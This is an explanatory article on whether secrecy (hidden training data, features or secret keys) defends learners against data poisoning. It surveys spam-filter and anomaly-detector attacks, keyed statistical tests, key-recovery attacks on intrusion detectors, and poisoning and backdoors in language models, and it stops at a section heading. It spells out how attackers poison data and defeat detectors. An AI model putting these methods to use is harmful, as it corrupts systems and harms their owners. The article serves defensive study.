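# Information-hiding defences against data poisoning

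## What is a causative attack, and why might hiding information hinder it?

A causative attack is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data from which the system learns. The attacker adds, removes or alters part of that data, and the system learns something its owner did not intend. Most researchers now call this data poisoning. An information-hiding defence tries to make poisoning harder by keeping from the attacker some fact about the system that would make the attack cheaper, such as which examples it trained on, which properties of those examples it measures, or how its random choices fell out. (Computer scientists also use "information hiding" for steganography, the concealment of messages inside other data. That is a different subject.)

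A group at the University of California, Berkeley, discussed information hiding in 2006, in an early attempt to classify attacks on learning systems. They recommended it as a defence against attackers who study a finished system, but doubted how much it would achieve even there. Whether it also works against attackers who corrupt the training data depends on what those attackers need to know.

### A spam filter that retrains

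The owner of a spam filter starts with a training set, a collection of past messages each labelled "spam" or "legitimate". The learner is the algorithm that turns the training set into a model, which is a rule for labelling new messages. It first reduces each message to features, measurable properties such as the presence or absence of a given word. Each message then corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The model splits that space into a spam region and a legitimate region, and the border between them is the decision boundary. An intrusion detector does the same with network traffic, using the labels "intrusion" and "normal".

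Spammers change their wording, so owners of spam filters retrain them on recent mail. This lets anyone who can email the owner add an example to the next training set. SpamBayes, an open-source filter that the Berkeley group studied at length, gives each word a spam score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose an attacker sends spam full of ordinary English words. The owner correctly marks it as spam, the filter retrains, and the scores of those words go up. The filter then starts sending legitimate mail that contains them to the spam folder, even though the attacker never touched its code.

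The damage a causative attack does depends on the poisoning budget, which is the number or fraction of training examples the attacker can add, remove or change. The fraction is usually written as η.

### The Berkeley taxonomy

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learners by influence, specificity and type of harm. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which leave training alone and try to discover information about the learner, for instance by probing it with test inputs or analysing it offline. Specificity ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few points to indiscriminate attacks, which succeed with any error of a broad kind. The harm can be to integrity, where hostile inputs are accepted as normal, or to availability, where the attack causes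 so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes useless and its owner may switch it off.

The axes are independent, which gives eight classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a filter that looks at single words. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends the harmless "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two contain the same words, so a filter that learns to accept the harmless message will accept the advertisement too. The flood of ordinary words described above is a causative availability attack, which a merchant might use to stop a competitor from receiving orders. A spammer who misspells suspicious words to get past an existing filter carries out an exploratory integrity attack. The paper's example of an exploratory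 availability attack is someone who forges the victim's address as the sender of a huge spam run, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) added loss of privacy as a further type of harm, in which the attacker uses the learner's responses to infer confidential facts about the training data.

An attacker can easily combine exploratory and causative attacks by probing a filter to find its boundary and then using the result to design poison. Secrecy is therefore worth considering as a defence against causative attacks too, even though the 2006 definition of an exploratory attack, which stresses discovering information, makes it natural to associate secrecy with exploratory attacks alone.

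### What a defender can hide

The training data is the most obvious information to hide. Huang and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that attackers have limited knowledge of it, because organisations often protect their users' data anyway. Complete secrecy is harder to assume. A spammer knows the messages he sent, an eavesdropper on a network may record the same traffic that the detector trains on, and an insider may see everything. Even an outsider knows roughly how often common words occur in email.

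A defender can also hide the features. Barreno (2008), in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, suggested keeping the learner's choice of features secret, or using a secret mapping to move the data into a different feature space. But many features are standard. Nearly everyone who classifies documents counts words, and an attacker may be able to approximate a specially chosen feature with a simpler one, as Huang and colleagues pointed out.

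The attacker may also know the algorithm and its settings, such as the score above which a message counts as spam. The Berkeley group consistently assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, which was true for SpamBayes because anyone could download its source code.

Finally, many learners make random choices, such as the starting state for training, and the defender can keep the outcome secret. A secret key works similarly. It is a randomly chosen value that fixes part of the defence's behaviour, and the defender can replace it at will. A random choice helps only if it changes what the learner learns, and Huang and colleagues noted that many starting states may lead to the same decision rule. They knew of no strong security guarantee from such randomness.

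An old rule of cryptography helps to rank these candidates. In an 1883 article on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Modern cryptographers follow the rule by publishing their algorithms and hiding only a key. A key is easier to keep secret than a design because it is short and fewer people need it, and the owner can replace a leaked key without building a new system. Huang and colleagues used this principle to guide their assumptions about what an attacker may know, but they warned that assuming the attacker knows everything can be too pessimistic, because such an attacker can reconstruct the learned classifier exactly.

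By this standard, only the random choices and the key are good secrets. A hidden algorithm is a poor one. Hidden features are somewhat better, although replacing them may mean redesigning the system. A training set also falls short because it is large and slow to collect, the attacker may have written part of it, and the defender cannot replace it after a leak.

In 2008, Barreno asked whether a secret could protect a learner as a key protects a cipher. Hiding facts about a learner looks like "security through obscurity", the practice of hoping that nobody finds out how a weak system works. But a good cryptosystem also relies on hiding something, its key, and doing so protects the encrypted information completely. The question is whether keeping some fact about a learner from attackers would make their task prohibitively difficult, rather than somewhat slower. Barreno left this open for attackers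 who reverse-engineer a classifier to find its errors, and it was, if anything, less settled for poisoning.

### What the 2006 paper proposed

Barreno and colleagues called their section on defences speculative and left it to future research to determine how well the techniques work. They matched defences to attacks as follows.

| Attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative, targeted | Regularization, randomization | Regularization, randomization |
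| Causative, indiscriminate | Regularization | Regularization |
| Exploratory, targeted | Information hiding, randomization | Information hiding |
| Exploratory, indiscriminate | Information hiding | (none) |

The 2006 paper proposes information hiding only as a defence against exploratory attacks, not against poisoning.

Regularization, the remedy they listed for every causative attack, does not depend on secrecy. An ordinary learner picks the rule f that makes the fewest or smallest errors on the training set. A regularized learner minimises those errors plus a penalty λJ(f), where J(f) measures how complex the rule is and λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. The penalty smooths the decision boundary, removing some of the fine structure that an attacker could exploit. It can also encode prior knowledge about sensible rules. Both effects make the learner depend less on the exact training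 data, which reduces the influence of poisoned and honest data alike. They acknowledged that the more a learner relies on prior knowledge, the less it can adapt.

Randomization, the only defence in the causative rows that goes beyond regularization, depends on the attacker not knowing a random outcome, although Barreno and colleagues did not classify it as information hiding. An attacker with one particular target has to do a certain amount of work to push the decision boundary past it. Barreno and colleagues argued that placing the boundary partly at random increases this work, provided that the attacker has imperfect feedback from the learner. An attacker who sees where the boundary ended up can calculate the required push as before. They restricted the defence to targeted attacks because a small shift of the boundary can change how a single point is classified while hardly affecting a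 broad class of points. Random placement also raises the learner's ordinary error rate, and they did not know how much randomness would be right. Later theoretical work examines whether the random choices need to stay secret.

The paper was sceptical about the value of keeping the training set secret. It compared two ways of deploying a detector. A detector that each customer trains separately has a secret classifier but little data, and it cannot learn about a new intrusion before meeting it. A detector with one global set of rules adapts faster, but an attacker who obtains a copy can test an intrusion on it at leisure and be sure that other installations will respond identically. The paper accepted that an attacker may sometimes have little access to the learner's information. But an attacker who knows anything about the problem knows something about the training set, so the paper concluded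 that it was unclear how much a defender gains by hiding that set. It considered hidden features realistic for systems with few deployments.

Barreno and colleagues note that if a system reveals when it denies a request, an attacker can probe it to map what it accepts. An attacker with no idea of the form of the decision boundary might need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, while one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen ones. The paper adds that knowledge of the boundary "could simplify other types of attacks". Its examples are evasion and an availability attack with manipulated normal points, so the claim that this knowledge also makes poisoning easier is partly an inference. It is a small inference, because in the paper's own model of a causative attack, described below, the attacker must know where the boundary is to place each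 poisoned point.

Beyond hiding information, the paper also considers actively deceiving the attacker, which it calls disinformation. If the learner can alter the data that the attacker sees, it can mislead the attacker about its decision boundary. A more elaborate version uses a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers. The defender leads the attacker to believe that a particular intrusion was missing from the training set. When the attacker tries that intrusion, the detector recognises it, and a sudden rise in such attempts reveals the attacker. In both versions, the attacker, rather than the learner, learns from poisoned data. The paper contains no experiments on either version, and the condition that the learner controls what the attacker sees is demanding.

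In their list of research directions, the authors asked how crucial it is to keep information secret and which attacks remain possible for an adversary who knows nothing about the system. Neither the rest of the list nor their next two papers settled these questions.

### What knowledge is worth to a poisoner

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues again discussed keeping training data secret and choosing features carefully to protect against exploratory attacks. They repeated Barreno's 2008 point that good training data has to resemble the real world, but the more it does, the more an outsider can guess about it. They also suggested limiting feedback, for instance by not sending bounce messages to spammers, or making it misleading. They expected these measures to increase the attacker's work but thought it impossible to close every feedback channel.

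For causative attacks, they recommended removing malicious training data and using learners that tolerate some of it. But they also wrote that a defence against causative attacks must address exploratory concerns, since a causative attacker can manipulate both the training data and later inputs. This gives information hiding a supporting role against poisoning.

The same paper contains an experiment that puts numbers on the value of knowledge. In what the authors call a focused attack on SpamBayes, the attacker wants one particular future email, say a rival's bid for a contract, to end up in the victim's spam folder. The attacker guesses some of the words in that email and sends spam that contains them. The authors fixed the poisoning budget at 1% of an inbox of about 1,000 messages, so about ten attack emails, and varied the share of the target's words that the attacker guessed correctly.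 SpamBayes has three labels, including "unsure", and the 35 target emails fared like this:

| Words guessed | Labelled legitimate | Labelled unsure | Labelled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 65% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 71% | 23% |
| 90% | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 14% | 86% |

With the same ten or so messages, the attacker goes from occasional success to near-certain success as they learn more of the wording of a future email. This is the clearest support in the early Berkeley work for the idea that poisoning is less effective when the attacker knows less. However, that wording is a secret between the victim and the correspondent, and the experiment does not test what happens when the defender hides the filter's training set or its features.

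An attacker with a broader aim needs much less information. In the dictionary attack, the spammer tries to ruin the filter in general by sending emails that contain every word in a list. When these emails made up 1% of the training set, an ordinary English dictionary left only 66% of legitimate mail correctly labelled. A list of 90,000 common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, reduced this to 47%, because it includes slang and misspellings that people use. An idealised attack with every possible word reduced it to 4.6%. Knowing how people write helps the attacker, but someone who knows only the victim's language can already make the filter close to worthless, and keeping the victim's mailbox secret would not prevent that.

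Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), the defence that stopped the dictionary attack, doesn't rely on a secret. It trains a filter with and without each new message, compares the two on messages with known labels, and rejects the new message if it causes substantially more errors. RONI rejected every dictionary message. It did poorly against the focused attack, because poison aimed at a single future email barely affects how the filter labels other mail. When the attacker knew all the words of the target, only 21% of the targets were labelled legitimate even with RONI. The focused attack also depended most on private knowledge, which is some reason to use both inspection and information hiding.

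Huang and colleagues reported a second case in 2011, a detector that monitors traffic on a large network for floods of hostile requests. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, and treats traffic that departs from the usual pattern as suspect. An attacker who plans a flood can send useless extra traffic, or chaff, along the same route during training, so that large swings on that route come to look normal. They compared an uninformed attacker, who adds chaff at random, with one who can see current traffic on the link where he injects it, and with one who knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The last is impossible in practice, but they included it to find the limits of the method. The attacker who saw only the local link raised the proportion of floods that escaped detection from 3.67% to 28%, with chaff that increased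 average traffic on the links by 10%. He could get the information he needed from one compromised link, so a damaging attack can require little knowledge.

They had suspected that randomness might help against integrity and availability attacks, but wrote that few positive results were known. The 2011 paper did describe strong results for randomized learners in protecting privacy, where the goal is to stop an attacker from learning about individual records.

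### The cost of poisoning when the defender hides nothing

To measure how much secrecy hinders an attack, we need to know how much effort the attack takes without it. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues calculated this for a very simple anomaly detector, a system that learns what normal data looks like and flags everything else. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019) traces the model to work on virus and intrusion detection, where designers began to worry that an adversary might systematically mislead their detectors.

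The detector draws a hypersphere of fixed radius R, a ball in as many dimensions as there are features, around the mean of its training data. It classifies points inside the ball as normal and points outside as anomalies. The detector retrains at intervals. Each time, it keeps all its old training points, adds the new points it classified as normal, discards the new anomalies, and moves the centre to the new mean.

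The attacker has an intrusion G that lies outside the ball and wants the detector to accept it as normal. The detector would discard G itself, so the attacker instead sends a point where the line from the centre to G meets the surface of the ball. The detector accepts this point, which shifts the mean, and the whole ball with it, slightly towards G. The attacker then repeats the process from the new surface. In the taxonomy, this is a targeted causative integrity attack.

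Its cost follows from how a mean behaves. If the training set already holds m points, one more point at distance R from the centre moves the centre by R/(m + 1). With N clean points at the start, then, the first attack point moves the ball by 1/(N + 1) of a radius, the next by 1/(N + 2), and so on. Early attack points stay in the training set and weigh the ball down, so each later one achieves less. After M attack points, placed one per retraining, the total movement in radii is

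1/(N + 1) + 1/(N + 2) + … + 1/(N + M),

which is always slightly less than the natural logarithm of (N + M)/N. Placing several points in the same round is less efficient, because none of them benefits from the movement that the others cause. To move the ball by D radii the attacker therefore needs

M ≥ N(e^D − 1).

A target three radii from the original centre lies two radii beyond the surface, so D = 2, and with N = 1,000 clean points the attacker needs about 6,389 points to reach it. For D = 1 the figure is about 1,718, and for D = 3 about 19,086. The number of points needed is proportional to the amount of clean data and grows exponentially with distance. It also rises if the attacker has a deadline. The best plan is then to multiply the size of the training set by the same factor in every round, and if the detector retrains only ten times, D = 2 takes about 8,313 points.

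The attacker in this calculation knows the algorithm, the features and the current state of the detector, and supplies every new point once the attack begins. The bound therefore describes the effort an attack takes when the defender hides nothing. An attacker who knows less cannot do better, so the guarantee holds even if every secret leaks, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

This guarantee is reassuring only under certain conditions. At D = 2 the attacker ends up controlling 86% of the training set, whereas SpamBayes failed when 1% was hostile. But a target just beyond the surface, at D = 0.1, takes only about 105 points to reach. Clean data at the start is also essential. Without it, the bound that Barreno and colleagues derived is e^(D − 1), which is less than three points for D = 2. The protection comes from the detector's long memory, but Huang and colleagues noted that a detector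 that never discards data becomes less and less able to follow normal changes. If legitimate traffic drifts by two radii, honest points move the ball just as slowly as hostile ones would.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) considers a more realistic case, in which the attacker supplies only a fraction of the new points. As the ball moves, innocent points begin to fall outside it. Once enough of them drop out, the attacker can move the ball quickly because fewer innocent points hold it back. The paper therefore also considers a safeguard that, again, does not depend on secrecy. The operator monitors the false alarm rate and, if it exceeds a set maximum, restores a safe earlier state and temporarily stops the updates.

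The 2006 paper doesn't calculate how many points an attacker would need without knowledge of the detector, but its arithmetic extends to a simple case in which the attacker knows the right direction but misjudges the radius. If a point is placed too far out, it falls outside the ball and the detector discards it. If it is placed only halfway to the surface, it moves the centre half as far as it could. Because D is in the exponent, placing every point halfway raises the number required to N(e^(2D) − 1), or about 53,600 for N = 1,000 and D = 2, more than eight times as many as when the attacker knows the radius. However, if the detector reveals which inputs it rejects, the attacker can test points along the line and halve the uncertainty each time. Seven tests locate the surface to within 1% of the initial search interval, which reduces the number of points required almost to its original level.

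## How can a secret key protect a learner from poisoned data?

A defender who suspects tampering can compare new training data with older, trusted data. Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) built such a comparison around a secret key in *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks*. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume the attacker knows the method but not the key, and so cannot tell which differences the comparison will detect. Two older intrusion detectors, Anagram and KIDS, also use a key, but their designers were mainly concerned with evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input to get it past a trained model.

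### Comparing a new batch with a trusted one

The defence of Cheng and colleagues screens data before it reaches the learner. A detection module compares each new batch with a sample of clean data that the defender already has. If the two differ too much, the module discards the batch. Otherwise, it passes the batch on for training. RONI, the defence that worked against dictionary attacks on SpamBayes, tests a message by measuring its effect on the trained filter. The keyed test uses only the data, so a defender can put it in front of any learner.

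The comparison uses a hypothesis test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the distributions are the same. A p-value near 0 is evidence of tampering, and a common rule is to reject a batch when p falls below 0.05. Cheng and colleagues chose non-parametric tests, which make no assumption about the shape of the distribution, because a defender rarely knows that shape for real training data.

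Their main example is the Mann-Whitney U test, which merges the two samples, ranks the values and calculates U from the ranks. U equals the number of pairs of one trusted value and one new value in which the new value is larger, with a tie counting as half. If the trusted values are 1 and 4 and the new ones are 2, 5 and 6, the new value is larger in five of the six pairs, so U = 5.

Suppose the samples contain n₀ and n₁ values. If they come from the same distribution, the new value should be larger in about half of the pairs, so U should be close to n₀n₁/2. Without ties, its standard deviation is

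σ = √(n₀n₁(n₀ + n₁ + 1)/12).

When each sample has more than about 20 values, U roughly follows a normal distribution, so the distance between U and n₀n₁/2, in units of σ, gives the p-value.

The test only measures which sample tends to have larger values, so it is easy to fool. Cheng and colleagues drew a million trusted values from N(0,3), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, and a million poisoned values that were each either −15 or 15. The two samples barely overlap. But a trusted value is almost always larger than −15 and smaller than 15, so the trusted value is the larger one in about half of the pairs. The test returned p = 0.99. An attacker can make the split exactly even by sending equal numbers of −15s and 15s.

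Other tests of this type have similar weaknesses. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2022) describes attacks that fool them by altering the data during testing and proposes defences that do not use a key.

### Secret polynomials

Cheng and colleagues' defence transforms both samples with a secret function before comparing them. The function is a polynomial R(x), such as x⁴ − x² + x, whose random coefficients are the key. The defender draws new coefficients before each test. An attacker can still balance his values around the trusted ones, but he does not know what values R will turn them into.

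For instance, squaring the values in the example puts nearly all the trusted ones between 0 and 81 and turns every poisoned one into 225. The poisoned value is now larger in almost every pair, and the p-value drops to nearly zero.

Cubing does not help. The poisoned values become −3,375 and 3,375, and the trusted values still lie between them. Because x³ preserves order and the Mann-Whitney test depends only on order, the p-value stays at 0.99. Cheng and colleagues observed the same effect for odd-degree polynomials in general when the poison lies far from the trusted data. A polynomial of even degree moves both extremes to the same side of the trusted values, and the test then detects every batch. For such poison, a single random polynomial gives either a very high or a very low p-value, so Cheng and colleagues warn that the defender has to choose the family of functions carefully. Other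 smooth functions would also work, provided that random selection produces functions that differ substantially.

The defender therefore uses several polynomials and combines the results with Stouffer's method. This converts each p-value into a z-value, z = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A p-value of 0.5 becomes 0, one of 0.05 becomes −1.64, and one close to 1 becomes a large positive number. If the ℓ tests are independent and the batch is honest, the sum of their z-values has variance ℓ, so

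Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_ℓ)/√ℓ

is again standard normal, and Φ(Z) is the combined p-value. Nine results of 0.2, none of them suspicious alone, combine to about 0.006. (The paper prints the divisor as ℓ, but the variance it gives implies √ℓ. With ℓ as the divisor, the nine results would combine to 0.2.)

### What the experiments tested

In the experiments, the trusted data came from N(0,1), and the attacker's batch contained only the values −q and q. Cheng and colleagues tried q = 3, 2, 1 and 0.5, with 50 values in each sample. They applied nine random polynomials of degree 4 and combined the p-values. For simplicity, they picked each coefficient from −1, 0 and 1 and excluded polynomials of degree below 2. They ran 1,000 simulations for each q and another 1,000 with an honest second sample. They also included the untransformed data as a control.

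For all four values of q, the combined p-values of the poisoned batches stayed close to zero, while honest batches seemed largely unaffected. The authors conclude that keyed testing detects poisoning with very high probability. They present the results as curves of sorted p-values but do not state how many poisoned and honest batches a defender would reject at a given threshold.

These results support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. The experiments used one-dimensional data, whereas an email or an image has thousands of dimensions. A test of one feature at a time would miss an attack that changes how features occur together but leaves each feature's distribution intact. It would also miss flipped labels, which leave the tested values unchanged, unless the defender tested each class separately. The authors mention that the module could use a multidimensional test, but they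 did not try one. They also did not train a learner, so the experiments do not measure how much harm the test prevents.

They also did not isolate the effect of secrecy, because the control was a test with no transformation rather than one with polynomials that the attacker knows. A public test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, would usually have caught the poison without any key. It compares the share of each sample that lies below a given point and finds the point where the two shares differ most. With 50 values in each sample, it rejects a batch at the 5% level if that gap exceeds about 0.27. The gap between N(0,1) and the values ±q is at least 0.31 for all four values of q.

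A key is most useful against an attacker who knows the method and adapts to it, but the experiments included no such attacker. They also used a very small key. Its polynomials, of degree 2 to 4 with coefficients of −1, 0 and 1, provide only 39 different tests, and an attacker could check a planned batch against all of them. The number is this low because adding a constant to a polynomial doesn't change the order of the transformed values, and reversing its sign only reverses the order, which doesn't affect a two-sided test. A real deployment could use finer coefficients.

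Stouffer's method has a weakness that finer coefficients would not fix. Suppose the attacker sends equally many values of −q and q, with q very large. Any odd-degree polynomial in the key leaves the samples balanced, so its test gives p = 1. The corresponding z-value is infinite and outweighs all the other results, however close to zero their p-values are, so the module accepts the batch. Cheng and colleagues don't discuss this attack, but it follows from their formulas. The attacker needs to know only that the key probably includes an odd-degree polynomial. The defender could prevent the attack by capping the p-values, using only even degrees, or combining the results differently.

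Stouffer's method also requires independent tests in theory, as the authors acknowledge in an appendix, but the nine tests are dependent because they all use the same 100 values. In the extreme case where all nine tests always agreed, a defender who rejected batches at a combined p-value of 0.05 would reject 29% of honest batches instead of 5%. The true figure depends on the polynomials. Methods for dependent tests exist, but the authors point out that the defender would need to know how the results depend on one another.

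### How much poison the test can miss

Every value in the attacker's test batches was poisoned. A real attacker often controls only a small part of the data, and the formulas for the Mann-Whitney test imply a limit on what it can detect in that case. The following calculation, which Cheng and colleagues do not make, needs only the mean and standard deviation of U given above.

Suppose a fraction α of the batch is poison and the rest is honest. An honest new value beats a trusted value in half of all pairs. A poisoned value beats it in some share s of pairs, which lies between 0 and 1. Overall, the new value is larger in a share

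(1 − α)/2 + αs

of pairs. This differs from one half by α(s − ½), which is at most α/2. The most conspicuous poison possible, with every value above or below all the trusted data, therefore shifts U by αn₀n₁/2. To reach the 5% threshold, the shift has to be 1.96σ. If both samples contain n values, this requires

α = 3.92 √((2n + 1)/12)/n,

or roughly 1.6/√n.

| Values in each sample | Smallest poisoned fraction that reaches the threshold | Number of poisoned values |
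|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 51 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | 160 |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 506 |

Even at these levels, the test would catch the batch only about half the time, because chance moves U up or down. Poison that blends in with the trusted data shifts U less, so it can make up a larger share of the batch.

The key does not change this limit. A polynomial moves the poisoned values, but they remain a fraction α of the batch, so the largest possible shift is still α/2. Combining several tests can make the defence somewhat more sensitive, but much less if they all use the same data. The attacks on SpamBayes succeeded with about ten messages in an inbox of 1,000. If a defender tested one feature of such a batch, ten poisoned messages would move U at most a fifth of the way to the threshold. For 1% poison to reach the threshold, each sample would need about 25,600 messages. Larger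 batches help, but the attacker can send a little poison in every batch.

Some poison may be hard to find by any inspection of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned training sets for language models that can survive defences applied to the data. Samples from one set look like ordinary questions and answers, including a formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit and a list of synonyms for "tenacious". Choosing a test in secret would help only if at least one of the possible tests can tell such examples from clean ones.

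### What else the keyed test needs

The defender needs a clean trusted sample. If it already contains poison, the test will tend to accept similar poison. The sample also has to stay up to date, because a keyed test cannot tell an attack from a legitimate change, such as a new kind of spam or a shift in customers' habits, and will discard both. Since the module throws away whole batches, an attacker could stop the learner from adapting by adding enough conspicuous data to get each batch rejected.

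Cheng and colleagues also assume that nobody can use the model until training ends. They warn that an attacker who can alternate between training and testing may be able to work out whether the learner accepted a poisoned sample, because an accepted sample changes how the model behaves. The defender draws new polynomials for each test, so the attacker would not obtain a lasting key, but he could gradually learn what kind of batch tends to pass.

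*Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attack that exploits this kind of feedback in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server. After each round, the attacker studies the new shared model and adjusts the next poisoned update so that it still looks like an honest participant's. The server doesn't use a keyed test, but it gives the attacker the same feedback that worried Cheng and colleagues.

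### Anagram: a secret mask

*Anagram* (Wang, Parekh and Stolfo, 2006) presents an intrusion detector with a secret that works rather like a key. During training, the detector records every n-gram, a sequence of n consecutive bytes, in the network traffic. It then scores each new packet, the unit in which networks send data, by the fraction of the packet's n-grams that were not in the training traffic. An attack usually contains byte sequences that the server has never received, so it gets a high score.

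An attacker can lower a packet's score, the fraction of its n-grams that are new, by surrounding the malicious bytes with normal text. This is called a mimicry attack. If 100 of a packet's 1,000 n-grams are new, it scores 0.1, and more padding lowers the score further. To make such padding harder to place, Wang and colleagues used a secret random mask to assign each byte to one of two parts. The detector scores the parts separately and keeps the higher score. If all 100 new n-grams fall in a part with 500 n-grams, the packet scores 0.2. The attacker does not know the mask, so he has to make the packet look normal however it is split.

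A completely random mask would break up most n-grams, so the mask had to assign bytes to each part in runs of at least ten. Wang and colleagues trained the detector on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server and tested it on the next 72 hours, using ten masks for each length of n-gram. They set the threshold so that the detector caught all the worms and viruses in the test. On average, the detector raised about as many false alarms with a mask as without one, but the number varied more, depending on the mask.

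These tests measured only ordinary detection, and the argument that the mask defeats mimicry is based on how the mask works. The mask does not protect against poisoning, because the detector uses it only after training. The detector checks both parts of a packet against the same model of normal traffic, so a malicious n-gram that is already in the model counts as normal in either part. Malicious n-grams can enter the model easily, because Anagram records an n-gram after a single appearance.

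Wang and colleagues considered a version in which each part has its own model, which would make training depend on the secret. They tried it on an earlier detector, PAYL, and reported that it stopped mimicry attacks but made the detector much slower. They did not report a poisoning experiment.

The detector was sensitive to bad training data, so its designers compiled a list of n-grams from published attack signatures and about 500 virus samples, and excluded these n-grams during training. They also ignored any packet with more than 5% of its n-grams on the list. This defence doesn't depend on a secret, and it can stop an attacker who reuses old code but not one who writes new code. The paper's introduction says that randomization is designed to defeat training attacks as well as mimicry, but a later section says that the work has not addressed training attacks and leaves randomization against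 them to future research.

The mask is a weak secret even against evasion. Pastrana, Orfila and colleagues (2014), in *Randomized Anagram revisited*, showed that an attacker can recover the mask if he can send packets of his choice for a short time and find out which ones raise an alarm. He constructs a packet that is just short of raising an alarm, then moves one unfamiliar byte along it. The alarm goes off when the byte enters the part with the highest score and stops when it leaves, which reveals where the mask divides the packet.

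Pastrana and colleagues also found that an attacker who knows the mask can evade the detector more easily than if there were no mask. Cutting up a packet creates unfamiliar n-grams at the joins, even in honest traffic, so the operator has to tolerate higher anomaly scores. The attacker can then hide malicious bytes at the joins. Pastrana and colleagues discuss a simple countermeasure.

### KIDS: a secret way of reading the data

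Mrdovic and Drazenovic (2010) went further with *KIDS* (Keyed Intrusion Detection System), making the learned model itself depend on a key. KIDS splits a packet's content into words, and the key specifies which byte values separate them. The detector learns which words, and which transitions between them, occur in normal traffic. An attacker without the key does not know what the words are and so cannot easily compose a packet from words found in normal traffic.

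In a 2010 presentation, Mrdovic and Drazenovic listed resistance to some attacks on the training data as a property of their method, but they reported no test of this. The key makes it harder to predict what the detector will learn from a given packet. A poisoner can often get around this by placing the intended attack, or harmless traffic containing the same byte sequences, in the training data, because the same content breaks into the same words each time, whatever the separators are. This method works equally well against Anagram, but the poison must still get past any other checks on the training data.

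Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues (2015) showed in *Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* that an attacker who can send requests and get feedback on them can recover the KIDS key with only a small number of queries. They presented attacks for two settings with different assumptions about the attacker.

The design of KIDS helps explain why. Suppose the attacker knows two normal words and can see the anomaly scores. To test whether a byte is a separator, he places it between the two words. If it is, the detector splits the string into two familiar words and gives a low score. If not, it treats the string as one long unfamiliar word and gives a higher score. A byte has 256 possible values, so 256 requests are enough to test them all. There are about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, but this does not protect the detector, because the attacker can test each byte separately. In a good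 cipher, a partly correct guess of the key does not help the attacker find the rest.

The keyed test of Cheng and colleagues avoids this problem by using a new key every time. Changing the key takes more work in KIDS, because a new set of separators requires learning a new model.

Researchers later applied similar ideas to images. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, built a classifier with a secret block that transforms its input. Their attacker lacks the key but knows the architecture, can observe the classifier's outputs, and can see the training data but not change it. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) extends key-based defences to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gives every classifier its own key, so that an attacker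 who reverse-engineers one copy does not automatically defeat the rest. Both works tested their defences only against evasion, not poisoning.

### Keys in recent work on poisoning

Secret keys are not currently an established defence against data poisoning. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, groups defences against poisoning by whether they act during training or when the model is in use, and describes effective defence as combining anomaly detection, robust optimisation and filtering of untrusted data. According to the survey, most defences that act during training are largely ineffective against stealthy poison, whose examples look statistically normal.

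An attacker may not need to know which defence he faces. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) considers an attacker who targets models that predict a number. He knows the training data, the features and the model, but not whether the defender uses any protection or what kind. The paper adds the risk of detection to the attacker's objective, and several defences failed to detect or mitigate the resulting attack. The paper acknowledges that an attack tailored to a known defence could do more damage. Still, the result suggests that hiding the choice of defence gives little security if the available defences are all designed to catch the same conspicuous kind of poison. The same could be true of a secret choice among similar tests.

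Someone other than the learner can also hold the key. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) considers people who poison data they publish but want authorised users to recognise it. They add a watermark, a faint pattern that a user can detect with the right key. The paper proves that a detector with an unrelated random key gives the same result, on average, for poisoned and clean data. This secrecy works against a learner who lacks the key, because it makes the poison harder to find.

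*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) proves that an attacker cannot use poisoned data alone to put a key-protected backdoor in a self-contained model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If it were key-protected, only the holder of the key could operate it, and a defender could not reconstruct it even with full access to the model. If the attacker supplies the key with the input, the defender can read it there. Otherwise the key can affect the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, and the paper shows that what a model learns this way lacks the required cryptographic hardness. To hide a key in the model's weights, the attacker would have to put it there another way, such as by editing the weights directly.

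## Is an attacker weaker when the training set is hidden?

Hiding the training set could help if attackers need to see it, even though it is a poor secret by Kerckhoffs's standard. In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2020) proved that attackers do need it for at least one learning problem. On that problem, an attacker who sees the training set almost always succeeds, while one who knows everything except the training set almost always fails.

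A data-aware attacker sees the clean training set before he chooses the poison. A data-oblivious attacker knows the learner and the distribution, meaning how likely each possible example is, but has to choose the poison without seeing which examples the defender collected.

### Two games

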